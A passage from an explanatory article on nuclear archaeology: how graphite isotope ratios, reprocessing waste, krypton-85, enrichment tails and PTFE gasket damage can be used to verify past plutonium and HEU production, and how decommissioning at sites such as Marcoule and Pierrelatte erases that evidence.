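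To measure it, the inspector looks for isotopes that would not otherwise be there. Graphite contains traces of calcium, for example, and a calcium-40 atom that absorbs a neutron becomes calcium-41. As long as only a small share of the calcium has changed:

calcium-41 atoms ≈ calcium-40 atoms × cross-section × fluence

The cross-section is a measured constant that describes how readily calcium-40 absorbs neutrons. The amount of calcium-41 indicates the total neutron exposure but not when it occurred.

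Few isotopes are suitable. Fetter set five conditions for a radioactive isotope that inspectors could use:

- It has a half-life of at least 100 years, so that the amount left does not depend on when the reactor ran.
- It does not exist in nature in significant amounts.
- It is not a noble gas, because those tend to escape.
- It is not a fission product, a heavy element such as uranium or plutonium, or a decay product of either, because leaking fuel could have left these on the core.
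- Slow neutrons produce it from isotopes that occur naturally.

Of the 67 isotopes that have long enough half-lives and do not exist in nature, only ten meet the other conditions, and each is usable only if the element it forms from is present in the core. Carbon-14 is not ideal for graphite, even though graphite is nearly pure carbon, because it also forms from nitrogen, and the amount of nitrogen in a core varies over the reactor's life. Eight parts per million of nitrogen produce as much carbon-14 as all the carbon does. Fetter preferred calcium-41 and nickel-59 for graphite, and nickel-59 and nickel-63 for steel.

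Laboratories can measure these isotopes to within a few percent. Fetter's overall uncertainty of about 10% is larger because the analyst also has to know the reactor's design and how it was run. Fetter acknowledged that 10% might seem optimistic, but argued that inspectors with complete and genuine records should do as well as the state, which typically knows its production to within several percent. The core is therefore not a fully independent check, because the estimate depends partly on the records it is supposed to test.

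The fluence also does not show what the operators used the neutrons for. Instead of irradiating uranium-238 to make plutonium, they could have irradiated lithium-6 to make tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that many warheads contain. Fetter considered it virtually impossible to distinguish the two kinds of production using the fluence. Each neutron makes one atom of either material, but a plutonium-239 atom is about 80 times as heavy as a tritium atom. A state could therefore hide 80 kg of plutonium, enough for 16 warheads at 5 kg each, by claiming to have made one extra kilogram of tritium. Inspectors could not check the claim by asking to see the tritium, because half of it decays every 12.3 years. Only about 43 grams of a kilogram made in 1970 would remain in 2026.

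The problem arises mainly in reactors that use heavy water, such as those at Savannah River in South Carolina, which made both materials. However, *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method* (Jung and Göttsche, 2022) mentions studies suggesting that isotope ratios can distinguish the two kinds of production to some extent.

### The graphite isotope ratio method

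Fetter's approach requires knowing how much of the original element the graphite contained, which varies widely. Samples from the first reactors at Hanford, the American plutonium site in Washington State, contained from 0.13 to 210 parts per million of calcium. In the 1990s the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) developed the graphite isotope ratio method, which avoids this problem. Analysts measure the ratio of two isotopes of the same impurity. They don't need to know how much of the impurity was there, because they know the isotopes were in their natural ratio before the reactor started.

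Boron is the easiest example. Natural boron has about one atom of boron-10 for every four of boron-11, a ratio of 0.25. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons very readily and turns into other elements, while boron-11 hardly changes. The ratio therefore falls as the reactor runs:

ratio now = natural ratio × e^(−cross-section × fluence)

In Jung and Göttsche's model of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, a boron-10 to boron-11 ratio of 0.04 corresponds to a fluence of about 1.5 × 10²¹ neutrons per square centimetre, with about 84% of the boron-10 gone. Doubling the fluence would reduce the ratio to about 0.006, and eventually too little boron-10 is left to measure. Analysts use titanium for reactors that have run longer or at higher power, because its isotope ratios change more slowly.

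The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert the isotope ratio in a graphite sample into the fluence at that spot.
2. Use a computer model of the reactor to calculate how much plutonium the nearby fuel produced for that fluence.
3. Combine the results from many spots into a map of the whole core, and add up the plutonium.

Gesh (2004), in *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer*, gives an example from BEPO, an early British research reactor. The boron and uranium ratios at one spot showed that the fuel there had produced about 0.16 grams of plutonium per centimetre of its length. A six-metre channel irradiated that heavily from end to end would have produced just under 100 grams. But fuel near the edges of a core receives fewer neutrons, and a large core can have 2,000 channels, too many to sample, so analysts fit a smooth curve through the spots they measure. This works well in graphite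 because neutrons travel a long way between collisions and the fluence changes gradually.

A remotely operated cutter goes into an empty fuel channel and removes a plug of graphite about 1 cm across and 2 cm long. Technicians must clean the plug thoroughly, because boron and lithium are common in the environment and failed fuel may have left uranium on the channel walls. Despite the contamination risk, Gesh recommends measuring uranium and plutonium isotopes too, which Fetter's conditions would have ruled out. Using several elements reduces the error as long as the cleaning works.

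### The test at Trawsfynydd

The method has had one full-scale test with published results. PNNL carried it out between 1995 and 1997 on a reactor at Trawsfynydd, a civilian power station in Wales that was just starting to be decommissioned. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) describes the test, for which the operator, Nuclear Electric, supplied the reactor's design and operating history but withheld its plutonium figures. According to PNNL's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate*, the analysts did not know the declared total when they made their own estimate.

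An estimate from 90 samples, based mainly on titanium, put plutonium production at 3.63 tonnes, with a standard error of 5.2%. Nuclear Electric's records agreed to within 0.3%.

The remarkably close agreement of 0.3% was probably partly luck, since a method with a true standard error of 5.2% would come that close only about one time in twenty. The analysts may also have overestimated their error, and one test is not enough to tell. Wood and colleagues note that the graphite contained so little titanium that the result required special statistical techniques to correct for a bias in the measurements. For planning an inspection, 5.2% is the safer figure. On 3.63 tonnes, it is about 190 kg, enough for 38 warheads at 5 kg each, whereas 0.3% is about 11 kg, enough for two.

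Trawsfynydd was also an easy case in some respects, with a cooperative owner and good records. Later error estimates show how much the records matter:

- PNNL first calculated a standard error of 7% for a typical production reactor with about 30 samples. This assumed that the analysts knew very little about how the reactor had run, and knew the temperature of the graphite only to within a 400 °C range.
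- Wood and colleagues redid the calculation with a 40 °C range and similarly better knowledge of the fuel. The error fell to 2.55%.
- Jung and Göttsche cite a further study that found 1.6% for a generic graphite reactor. In their own simulations of Yongbyon, the uncertainty was 3.4% if inspectors knew the fuel's burnup fairly well and 8.4% if they knew it only roughly. For a heavy-water reactor the equivalent figures were 7% and 10%.

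Burnup matters because some of the plutonium splits if it stays in the reactor for long. The same number of neutrons can therefore correspond to different amounts of plutonium, depending on how often the operators changed the fuel.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because Jung and Göttsche give ranges meant to cover 95% of the possible values, while the others are standard errors, which should be roughly doubled to cover the same share. Jung and Göttsche also simulated only one spot in each core and left out some sources of error that earlier work had found important, such as the exact size of the fuel rods. Still, the gap between 3.4% and 8.4% is a reasonable guide to how much losing the refuelling records increases the error. For North Korea's roughly 35 kg of plutonium, the error would be 1.2 kg with the records and 2.9 kg without them, both less than the 5 kg assumed for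 one warhead.

The amounts are far larger for Russia, which made all its weapon plutonium in 13 graphite reactors. Wood and colleagues calculate that if the estimate for each reactor had an independent error of 5%, the error on the total would be only about 1.4%, because some estimates would be too high and others too low. If the total were 125 tonnes, one of the outside estimates they quote, the error would be 1.75 tonnes, enough for 350 warheads. But the errors would not be fully independent, because the reactors have similar designs and a mistake in the computer model would push every estimate in the same direction. In the worst case the error would stay at 5%, enough for 1,250 warheads. Even that would be a big improvement on outside estimates, which in 2002 were uncertain by tens of tonnes.

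Russian cores have other complications. Operators replaced the graphite sleeves lining the fuel channels, so a sample from a sleeve would show only part of the reactor's history. Several reactors had leaks, and the water may have carried in fresh impurities with natural isotope ratios, which would make the reactor appear to have run less than it did. In a few cases fuel melted into the graphite. Wood and colleagues think inspectors could work around these problems by choosing their sampling spots carefully.

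Kretzschmar, Ostermann and Rademacher, who studied nuclear archaeology partly as a social and political process, expect its uncertainties to remain significant because information is missing and decades of operation are complex. That seems right for large programmes. For a single small reactor like Yongbyon, the physics is probably good enough already, and the main difficulty is access.

### What dismantling destroys

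Because the graphite method uses stable or very long-lived isotopes, a core that shut down in 1965 provides evidence as good in 2026 as it did then. Inspectors lose that evidence when someone dismantles the core.

Dismantling does not change the isotopes in the graphite, so an analyst can still measure the fluence in any piece. But once crews have cut up the blocks and packed them into waste containers, the analyst can no longer tell where in the core a piece came from. Location matters because a block from the centre may have received many times as many neutrons as one from the edge. Wood and colleagues warn that complete disassembly would make the problem much more difficult.

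A sample's position in the reactor matters for fuel as well as graphite. In 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the Yongbyon reactor without letting inspectors select and mark the ones they wanted to measure. The rods still existed, but the IAEA said it could no longer use them to reconstruct the reactor's history, because nobody could reliably say where in the reactor each had been.

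Owners of old reactors broadly have three options. They choose among them based on cost, radiation and waste disposal, and rarely consider what inspectors might want in fifty years.

Immediate dismantling is the worst option for verification because it leaves inspectors with boxes of unlabelled graphite. There are still good reasons to do it, since it puts the site back into use soonest and employs people who still know the plant. Crews could avoid most of the damage to verification by numbering the blocks as they removed them.

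Sealed storage is the best option for verification. The owner removes the fuel, demolishes the outer buildings and encloses the core for decades while its radioactivity declines. At Hanford, contractors call this "cocooning" and design the steel enclosures to last up to 75 years. The graphite stays in place, and inspectors could reach it by opening the enclosure. But storage only postpones dismantling, and the people who ran the reactor will probably be dead by the time it is dismantled.

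Entombment means permanently filling the reactor with concrete or clay. It keeps every graphite block in position, but inspectors would have to drill through the filling to take samples. In 2002 one Russian reactor already had a layer of concrete on top of its graphite, which Wood and colleagues thought inspectors could get around. A completely filled core would be harder to sample. Wet concrete might also carry calcium and other impurities into the graphite, much as leaking cooling water does, though the effect on a sample would depend on how deep it came from.

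With any of the three, the owner could take samples first. Ninety plugs of the size Gesh describes would weigh about a quarter of a kilogram. Sampling at Trawsfynydd cost £90,500. At Hanford it would have cost nearly $1 million in 1995, mainly because of safety rules and metal liners in the channels, but that is still a very small fraction of the cost of decommissioning a reactor. The samples would be much less useful if the state took them alone, because others could later accuse it of choosing them from the edge of the core. Foreign observers would need to watch the sampling and seal the containers.

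### Marcoule

The reactors at Marcoule in southern France, once the country's main plutonium site, are less dismantled than France has suggested. *Dismantling of plants for the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons* (2010), France's paper for a treaty conference that year, calls France "the only State to have closed and dismantled all of its facilities" for making fissile material for weapons.

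The oldest, G1, started up in January 1956 and shut down in October 1968. *The INFODEM Information Centre at CEA Marcoule* (Garnier, 2016) describes its history since then. Workers removed the fuel and main components, and in 2003 they toppled the chimney. In 2014 the French atomic energy commission (CEA) opened an exhibition about nuclear decommissioning in the reactor's main hall, which the public can visit without protective clothing. The graphite is still inside G1 and its two larger successors, G2 and G3. The CEA plans to remove it when France has somewhere to put it, and until then treats the reactors as storage for their own waste.

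France has not used the word "dismantled" consistently. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023), France more recently told other treaty members that it was decommissioning its former production facilities, which describes Marcoule more accurately. The inconsistency is not a sign of bad faith, because France wanted to tell other governments that the reactors cannot make plutonium again, and in their present state they cannot.

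The delay happens to help inspectors. France has never published how much plutonium it made for weapons, and the outside estimate of 6 tonnes has an error of about 1 tonne, which measurements of the three cores could reduce. G1 had a thermal power of 46 megawatts, so by Fetter's rule of a gram per megawatt-day it would have made about 215 kg of plutonium if it had never stopped. It actually made less, so a 5% error would be at most about 11 kg. G2 and G3 were several times as powerful, so measuring their cores would account for most of the reduction in error. While developing its method, PNNL measured the impurities in an old sample of G2's graphite and found enough of them to be useful.

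The cores would not account for all the plutonium. Marcoule also had two heavy-water reactors, the Célestins, which made tritium as well as plutonium and so raise the problem Fetter described. Some plutonium may also have come from civilian power reactors.

France moved faster with the reprocessing plant next door, UP1, which had received its first spent fuel from G1 in July 1958. In January 1996 President Jacques Chirac announced the permanent closure of the country's facilities for making weapon material (CEA 2026), and the government ordered UP1's dismantling. Garnier puts the cost at more than €5 billion. France has also dismantled its military enrichment plant, which had no graphite core to leave behind. At Marcoule, the evidence of how much plutonium the reactors made has therefore outlasted much of the evidence of how much UP1 separated.

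It is hard to say how long the graphite will stay. In March 2026, an expert group advising France's nuclear safety authority was still examining how the power company EDF should manage graphite waste from its old reactors, according to ASNR's *Avis du GPDEM des 18 et 19 mars 2026* (2026). EDF's reactors are civilian, but Marcoule's graphite needs the same kind of disposal site. Once such a site opens, the CEA will have a good reason to empty the cores.

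Other countries' production reactors are in various states. The last column gives the year to which each entry applies.

| Country | Production reactors | State of the cores | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9 graphite (Hanford), 5 heavy-water (Savannah River) | Hanford: one is a museum, seven are cocooned, one is still to be enclosed. Savannah River: two filled with concrete, three shut down | 2025 |
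| Russia | 13 graphite | All shut down by 2010; at least one, at Seversk, entombed in clay | 2015 |
| Britain | 10 graphite (Windscale, Calder Hall, Chapelcross) | All shut down with their graphite in place; one at Windscale still holds fuel damaged in a fire in 1957 | 2025 |
| France | 3 graphite, 2 heavy-water (Marcoule) | All shut down; graphite still in place | 2016 |
| North Korea | 1 graphite (Yongbyon) | Operating | 2025 |

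The graphite cores have survived surprisingly well, mostly because graphite waste is difficult to dispose of. Wood and colleagues reported in 2002 that Russia would keep its cores intact in storage, but Seversk entombed one in clay in 2015, and the Russian nuclear industry has since treated this as a model for others. Taking samples from Russian reactors would be much easier before they are entombed.

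### What reprocessing waste can show

A reactor core can't show how much plutonium the state separated, because some of what the reactor produced stays in fuel that is never reprocessed and some is lost in reprocessing waste. Wood and colleagues put the uncertainty from reprocessing losses at 1–2% of total production and argue that there is little point in making the graphite method more accurate than that.

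Reprocessing waste contains most of what was in the spent fuel except the uranium and plutonium, of which only traces remain. Its mix of isotopes depends on the type of reactor, the burnup and how long ago the fuel left the reactor. The waste can remain in tanks for years after the reactor and the reprocessing plant are gone.

The best-known use of this evidence is the IAEA's challenge to North Korea's 1992 declaration. North Korea said it had reprocessed only some damaged fuel rods, once, in 1990, and that they had contained 84 grams of plutonium. Inspectors found that this plutonium contained 2.4% plutonium-240, while the plutonium in the waste contained about 2.25%, as Göttsche recounts in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*.

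If there had been only one batch, the two figures should have matched, because reprocessing separates elements, not isotopes. The lower figure in the waste meant that North Korea had also separated plutonium from fuel with a lower burnup. But inspectors could not calculate how much from this figure alone. The plutonium in the waste would be 2.25% plutonium-240 if three-quarters of it came from a hidden batch with 2.2%, or if three-eighths came from one with 2.0%. The IAEA also could not establish whether the hidden plutonium came from the Yongbyon reactor, a Soviet-supplied research reactor nearby, or both.

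Measuring more isotopes should narrow this down. Göttsche tested this idea by simulating a tank that held waste from both the declared run and the hidden one. The declared run was 10 years old, with a burnup of 1.8 megawatt-days per kilogram, and the hidden one was 30 years old, with a burnup of 0.8. The simulation assumed that inspectors measured five isotopes, each to within 5%. Two, molybdenum-95 and neodymium-142, are stable and help determine the burnup. The other three decay at different rates, which helps determine the age. After 40,000 calculations, the computer recovered the burnup and age of both runs and the proportions of the mixture, even without using the state's declaration.

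*Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche, 2024), a later study by the same group, was less encouraging. It used a larger set of isotopes and two kinds of test. In one, each sample came from a single batch of fuel, and the computer had to identify which of three reactor types had produced it. It was right in 598 of 600 cases, and in 573 it also recovered the burnup, age, enrichment and power density.

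The other test used mixtures of two batches, as in Göttsche's example. The method generally worked if at least one batch had a high burnup, but mostly failed if both had low burnups, of 1.5 and 3 megawatt-days per kilogram. Weapon plutonium comes from low-burnup fuel, so the method couldn't separate one weapons run from another. It could still show that the burnup was low, which might be enough to contradict a state that claimed to have reprocessed only power-station fuel.

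The two studies probably differ because they made different assumptions in advance. Göttsche considered only burnups between 0 and 3, while Jung and colleagues allowed anything from 0.5 to 50 in a different type of reactor and assumed measurement errors of 10% instead of 5%. An inspector who already knew that the waste came from a plutonium production reactor could reasonably use the narrower range. So the success with low-burnup batches may be real, but it depends on reliable information about the site. Neither study used samples from an actual tank.

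Actual tanks are harder to analyse, partly because they may contain waste from dozens of production runs. Decay makes dating possible, but it also removes the isotopes used for it. Europium-154, one of Göttsche's five isotopes, has a half-life of about 8.6 years, so 9% of it is left after 30 years and less than 1% after 60. Caesium-137 and strontium-90 last longer, with half-lives of around 30 years, but without the faster-decaying europium-154 an analyst will find it harder to tell two old runs apart. Stable isotopes still show the burnup after that, but they give much less indication of when the fuel was in the reactor.

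The chemistry of the waste also affects how easily it can be measured. American operators stored much of their waste in carbon-steel tanks, where some of it settled into sludge. A 2000 US National Academy of Sciences study, which Göttsche quotes, found that thorough sampling of what remains in such tanks is not practical. Göttsche adds that other states, including some in Europe, keep their waste in a different chemical form that is easier to measure.

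Many operators eventually turn the waste into glass (vitrification). They mix it with glass-forming materials, melt it at over 1,000 °C and pour it into steel canisters. Some elements, such as caesium, partly evaporate in the heat, so ratios between different elements become unreliable. Isotopes of the same element evaporate together, so their ratios stay the same. Jung and colleagues used only ratios of this kind, so their method should in principle work on glass. But operators often blend waste from several tanks to keep the glass consistent, which makes the mixing problem worse. Inspectors would also have to cut a sample from a dangerously radioactive canister by remote control. Once the canisters are deep underground, anyone is unlikely to bring them back up for an inspection.

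A vitrification plant is a convenient last place to sample liquid waste, since the waste has to pass through it anyway. France began vitrifying Marcoule's waste in 1978. At Hanford, vitrification started only in October 2025, with the less radioactive part of the tank waste.

Waste is also a poor guide to total production. Early in its programme, PNNL checked whether the by-products of Hanford's fuel-making and waste processing could be used to estimate how much plutonium the site had made. Wood and colleagues report that the by-products correlated only weakly with plutonium production. Waste analysis is better for testing a state's account of what it did, as in North Korea, than for estimating total production.

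### Why the American waste estimates rose

Any error in the estimate of plutonium in waste directly affects the estimate of the expected stock, and the American waste estimates have changed considerably. At Hanford alone, the government's 1996 figure was 1.1 tonnes. Wood and colleagues note that by 2002 clean-up contractors believed slightly less than 2 tonnes remained in the waste and the soil. Göttsche cites a 2011 estimate of 4 tonnes by the researcher Robert Alvarez.

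One of Hanford's underground disposal structures may have held 150 kg of plutonium instead of the 27 kg officials had assumed. The plutonium was concentrated enough that water seeping in could have started a nuclear chain reaction. If a site's owner can be wrong by a factor of five about something this dangerous, a foreign inspector should not rely heavily on the owner's waste records.

Hanford produced about 67 tonnes of plutonium in total, so the estimated loss rose from under 2% to about 6% of production. This makes the 1–2% that Wood and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in reprocessing losses look too small, although the comparison is not exact because some of the waste came from later stages of processing. Measuring a country's reactors very accurately may be of little use if its waste accounts are this bad.

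The US total for plutonium in waste rose from 3.4 to 12.7 tonnes. Excluding reclassified material, the increase was 5.6 tonnes, enough for about 1,120 warheads. There is no reason to suspect that the United States invented any of this, and its critics had been pressing it to admit to more plutonium in the ground. But a state that wanted to hide 5.6 tonnes of plutonium could make the same announcement.

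### Krypton-85 in the air

Cutting up and dissolving spent fuel during reprocessing also releases krypton-85, which most plants have vented into the air. It is a noble gas, so it does not react with anything or wash out in the rain, and it spreads around the world. This makes it one of the few traces of plutonium production that other countries can collect without permission.

About three in every thousand uranium-235 atoms that split produce an atom of krypton-85. Separating 5 kg of weapon-grade plutonium from fresh spent fuel therefore releases roughly 80 terabecquerels of the gas (a terabecquerel is a million million decays per second). Subtracting the known plants' releases from the total krypton-85 in the world's air leaves the amount that must have come from other sources. In the 1980s Frank von Hippel, David Albright and Barbara Levi used this approach to estimate how much plutonium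 the Soviet Union had separated.

The method worked best when there were few reprocessing plants. Krypton from civilian reprocessing has since swamped the military signal. La Hague, the French plant for power-station fuel, has in many years released more than 200,000 terabecquerels of krypton. At that rate, it would take only three or four hours to release as much as comes from separating a bomb's worth of military plutonium. Power-station fuel also stays in the reactor much longer than fuel used to make military plutonium, and releases several times as much krypton for each kilogram of plutonium. A small error in the figures for civilian plants could easily hide the krypton from a whole weapons programme.

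Krypton-85 also decays, with a half-life of about 11 years. Less than 2% of the amount released in 1960 is left in 2026, and nobody can distinguish it from gas released last year. A state can reduce its releases by letting the fuel cool for about a decade before reprocessing it, or by trapping the gas.

Sampling the air in 2026 would therefore reveal almost nothing about plutonium separated in the Cold War. Measurements of atmospheric krypton-85 taken at the time are still useful. Laboratories in Freiburg, Germany, have measured it since the 1970s. These measurements are also records, so they can be used only if someone preserves them.

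## Enrichment plants and the depleted uranium they leave

Past HEU production is harder to reconstruct than past plutonium production, mainly because enrichment only sorts existing uranium atoms. A reactor changes some of the atoms in its permanent parts, and an inspector can count these decades later. After an enrichment plant shuts down, the main physical evidence of what it made is a large quantity of depleted uranium, which owners tend to regard as waste or cheap raw material.

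### What the weight of the tails leaves open

The calculation behind Fetter's example of 1,000 kg of tails is a simple mass balance:

product mass = tails mass × (F − T) ÷ (P − F)

F, T and P are the percentages of uranium-235 in the feed, tails and product. Natural uranium contains 0.711%. If the tails contain 0.2% and the product 93%, producing 1,000 kg of tails also yields 1,000 × 0.511 ÷ 92.289, or about 5.5 kg of HEU. If the product contains 3%, it yields about 220 kg of low-enriched uranium. The tails have the same weight and uranium-235 content in both cases.

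The design of a plant does not show what it produced either. An inspector can count the stages to see whether a plant could have made HEU, but Fetter warns that operators could switch a plant between LEU and HEU without anyone noticing. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, reports that South Africa's Y-Plant, a pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria, made HEU for bombs for most of its life but made reactor fuel enriched to 3.25% from June to December 1986.

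### Why a third isotope helps

Natural uranium also contains about 54 parts per million of uranium-234 by weight. This isotope is lighter than uranium-235, so enrichment concentrates it in the product even more strongly. Fetter proposed using the small amount left in the tails to work out what the plant had made.

Each stage of an enrichment plant sends slightly enriched uranium up the chain and slightly depleted uranium back down. Mixing uranium of different compositions wastes work, so designers try to make the uranium coming down match the uranium it joins. A perfect match, which would leave no information about the product in the tails, is possible with two isotopes but not with three. If the designers match the uranium-235, the uranium coming down has too little uranium-234, because a larger share of it has gone up. A plant making HEU needs a longer chain of enriching stages than one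 making reactor fuel, so its tails end up with less uranium-234.

Fetter calculated the effect for tails containing 0.2% uranium-235. The last column follows from those figures.

| Uranium-235 in the product | Uranium-234 in the tails (parts per million) | Ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.27 | 242 |
| 3% | 7.19 | 278 |
| 4% | 7.02 | 285 |
| 20% | 6.52 | 307 |
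| 80% | 6.410 | 312 |
| 90% | 6.405 | 312 |

The ratio in the tails is 10–12% higher when a plant makes weapon-grade uranium than when it makes reactor fuel enriched to 3 or 4%. Good mass spectrometers can measure such ratios to within 0.1% or better, so this difference should be easy to detect. The ratio changes much less at higher enrichments. It differs by less than 2% between tails from making 20% uranium and tails from making 90% uranium, and by less than 0.1% between 80% and 90%.

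In practice, an inspector would:

1. measure the uranium-235 and uranium-234 in the tails;
2. find out how much uranium-234 the feed contained, by testing leftover feed, ore from the same mines or the product itself;
3. calculate which product enrichment would have left those tails;
4. weigh the tails and use the mass balance to work out how much product they correspond to.

### How well the method works

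The second step can be unreliable because the uranium-234 content of natural uranium varies. Uranium-238 decays into thorium, then protactinium, then uranium-234. Water can carry the thorium and protactinium out of the ore before they become uranium-234, and the amount it removes depends on the mine. Fetter notes that the uranium-234 content can vary by more than 10% between samples, which is as large as the difference the inspector is looking for.

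In *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants*, Sharp (2013) used simulations to show that the method works well if the inspector knows the feed exactly and has all the tails. A 1% error in measuring the uranium-234 shifts the calculated enrichment of reactor fuel by only about one percentage point, and real measurements should have much smaller errors.

Estimating the mass of HEU is harder. Sharp found that, with measurements accurate to 0.1%, an inspector could calculate the mass of product to within 1% for uranium enriched to 4%, but only to within 13% for uranium enriched to 90%. The values in Fetter's table barely change at high enrichments, so the inspector can tell that the product was highly enriched but not whether it was enriched to 80% or 90%. The same tails correspond to a greater mass of product at 80%.

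The 13% may be less serious than it looks. By the mass balance, 1,000 kg of tails at 0.2% correspond to 6.4 kg of product at 80% or 5.7 kg at 90%, but both contain about 5.15 kg of uranium-235. The tails can therefore be used to estimate the amount of uranium-235 in the HEU much more accurately than the HEU's total weight, if the feed was natural uranium and none of the tails are missing.

Inspectors will often not know the feed well. According to Sharp, in 1980 South Africa produced 6,000 tonnes of uranium from more than 20 mines and fed about 200 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that enrichment plants process) into the Y-Plant. Nobody is likely to know which mines supplied the uranium in those 200 tonnes.

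Sharp simulated 5,000 sets of tails from making uranium enriched to either 4% (reactor fuel) or 93% (highly enriched uranium, or HEU), then tried to identify the product by assuming an average feed. The results depended on how much the uranium-234 content of natural uranium varies. The method identified every set correctly within one published range, 51 to 54 atoms of uranium-234 per million. Within the wider range given by the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, 50 to 59, it mistook reactor fuel for HEU in nearly a quarter of the possible cases, and HEU for reactor fuel in roughly another quarter. An inspector can adjust the assumed feed to catch every case of HEU, but this causes more false alarms.

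The quantity of tails can also help show whether a plant made reactor fuel or HEU, because a plant of a given capacity leaves more tails per year when it makes reactor fuel. In Sharp's simulations, this difference was enough to tell the two apart when the capacity was known to within 10%, but not when the yearly quantity of tails was also uncertain by 10%. An inspector would need to know that quantity to within about 5% to keep false alarms to about 5%. Sharp also admits that an inspector probably could not establish a plant's capacity to within 10% from evidence that the state could not falsify. It is more realistic to check whether a declared capacity is consistent with the surviving records.

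This applies to a plant with one feed and one product. Some large American plants produced low-enriched uranium and HEU at the same time, which gave their tails an intermediate uranium-234 content. Fetter concedes that an inspector could not work out the enrichment of both products from such tails without more information. The inspector could still check whether the tails fit the operating records, but other production histories might fit the tails equally well.

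### Whether a state could hide its tails

A state could hide tails, tamper with them or falsify the records about them. Sharp examined several such schemes for a plant like South Africa's and found that none was impossible, but each would leave inconsistencies elsewhere, such as in the plant's electricity use, its uranium deliveries or what its former staff told inspectors.

Experts disagree about how hard it would be to hide the tails. Fetter estimated that concealing 10% of American HEU production would mean hiding 100,000 tonnes of depleted uranium. That looks too high, since by Fetter's own ratio, producing a tenth of the declared American total of 1,045 tonnes of HEU would leave about 19,000 tonnes of tails, which is still a huge amount to hide. However, Connick, Hirst and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction*,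 call hiding the containers "trivially easy".

Both views are reasonable, but for programmes of different sizes. By Fetter's ratio, making 25 kg of HEU leaves about 4.5 tonnes of tails, less than half the capacity of one 12-tonne container. Inspectors would probably notice if a tenth of the American tails had disappeared, but they could easily overlook the loss of a single container.

### Radiation damage in plastic seals

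Because the tails method has weaknesses, researchers have looked for evidence in the plant itself. According to Connick and colleagues, two US Department of Energy laboratories tried this in 1993 and found nothing reliable. PNNL later proposed six methods based on the thin layer of corrosion inside the equipment, but the samples must be handled extremely delicately, and heat and moisture can alter them.

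Connick and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead studied the PTFE (Teflon) gaskets that can seal pipe joints in enrichment plants. As uranium gas flows past, some of its atoms decay and release alpha particles, which penetrate about 20 micrometres into the plastic, less than the thickness of a human hair. The particles permanently break some of the long molecules in the PTFE.

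Uranium-234 is useful here too. It decays much faster than the other isotopes, so it produces about 97% of the alpha particles from weapon-grade uranium despite being only about 1% of the material. Weapon-grade uranium therefore damages the gasket much more than the same amount of reactor fuel.

The team measured the damage by the heat PTFE releases when it solidifies after melting. Damaged PTFE releases more heat because its shorter molecules crystallise more easily. The researchers had no gaskets from an enrichment plant, so they used an accelerator to fire helium nuclei, which are the same as alpha particles, into thin PTFE film at doses similar to those a gasket would receive in a year. They then melted the samples, measured the heat released on cooling, and used the trend to estimate the result for three levels of enrichment.

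| One year of exposure to | Heat released (joules per gram) |
|---|---|
| No uranium | 18.9 |
| 5% uranium | 20.5 |
| 20% uranium | 22.9 |
| 90% uranium | 27.3 |

The differences were statistically clear with only 10–20 measurements at each dose. According to Connick and colleagues, the method could detect the production of less than one weapon's worth of HEU.

They also cut five of the most heavily irradiated samples into slices about a micrometre thick and measured each one. The damage faded at roughly the predicted depth of 20 micrometres, although the boundary was blurred. The undamaged plastic underneath can serve as a control because it came from the same batch and spent the same years in the same place. The depth pattern would also make forgery harder, because a beam or another radioactive source would leave a different pattern.

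A single gasket cannot show whether a plant made a small amount of HEU or a large amount of reactor fuel. The plant would have to make about 280 times as much 5% uranium as 90% uranium to cause the same damage. Connick and colleagues argue that that much reactor fuel would be hard to overlook. This is true for a plant that claims to have made very little, but less so for a commercial one. Making 7 tonnes of reactor fuel would cause the same damage as making 25 kg of HEU, and each of South Africa's two power reactors needs about 24 tonnes of fuel a year. Samples from several points in the plant would resolve the ambiguity, because the enrichment differs from stage to stage.

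The method therefore requires gaskets from known positions, the pipe diameter and the gas pressure. The gaskets must also be original, because one installed during maintenance would only record the years since then. Nobody knows yet how well the method would work on plastic that has spent thirty years in a real plant. Gaseous diffusion plants, which made most of today's weapon-grade uranium, ran at higher pressures than centrifuges and would have given their gaskets larger doses. Connick and colleagues think the method might extend to these plants but did not test this.

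If the method works, the benefit could be large. Connick and colleagues cite an uncertainty of 120 tonnes in the world's past HEU production, equal to about 5,000 weapons. The samples would be tiny, so inspectors could take them without damaging a working plant, but they could not sample a plant that its owner had already scrapped.

### Dismantled plants

France built its military enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, in the Rhône valley, in the early 1960s. Its several linked gaseous diffusion units took uranium from low to high enrichment. *D&D of the French High Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2003) records that the plant shut permanently in June 1996, a few months after President Chirac's announcement.

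The CEA describes the dismantling of France's production plants as irreversible. At Pierrelatte the work also removed the pipes and seals that might have shown how much HEU the plant had made. Reducing the 6-tonne error in the outside estimate of France's military HEU would now depend on French records and whatever tails France has kept.

A much larger civilian plant nearby, Georges Besse I, made reactor fuel by gaseous diffusion for 33 years until it closed in 2012, and its owner, Orano, has permission to dismantle it too, according to World Nuclear News' *Orano to start dismantling Georges Besse enrichment plant*. The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, still listed it as undergoing decommissioning in its annual report for 2024.

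Before dismantling began, workers rinsed the inside of the plant with chlorine trifluoride, a gas that reacts with solid uranium deposits and removes them. Chambon, Bonnetaud and colleagues (2014) reported on the early months of this work. Rinsing makes the equipment safer to take apart, but it presumably also removes much of the evidence that a method based on surface deposits would need, including uranium particles that a laboratory might have dated. The damage inside a PTFE gasket might survive rinsing, but it would be of little use once the gasket had been discarded among thousands of others.

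No one seriously suspects Georges Besse I of making bomb material. The worry is that ordinary decommissioning would look the same at a plant that had made it. Before demolition, someone could collect and label a few gaskets from each part of a plant, which would take up very little space.

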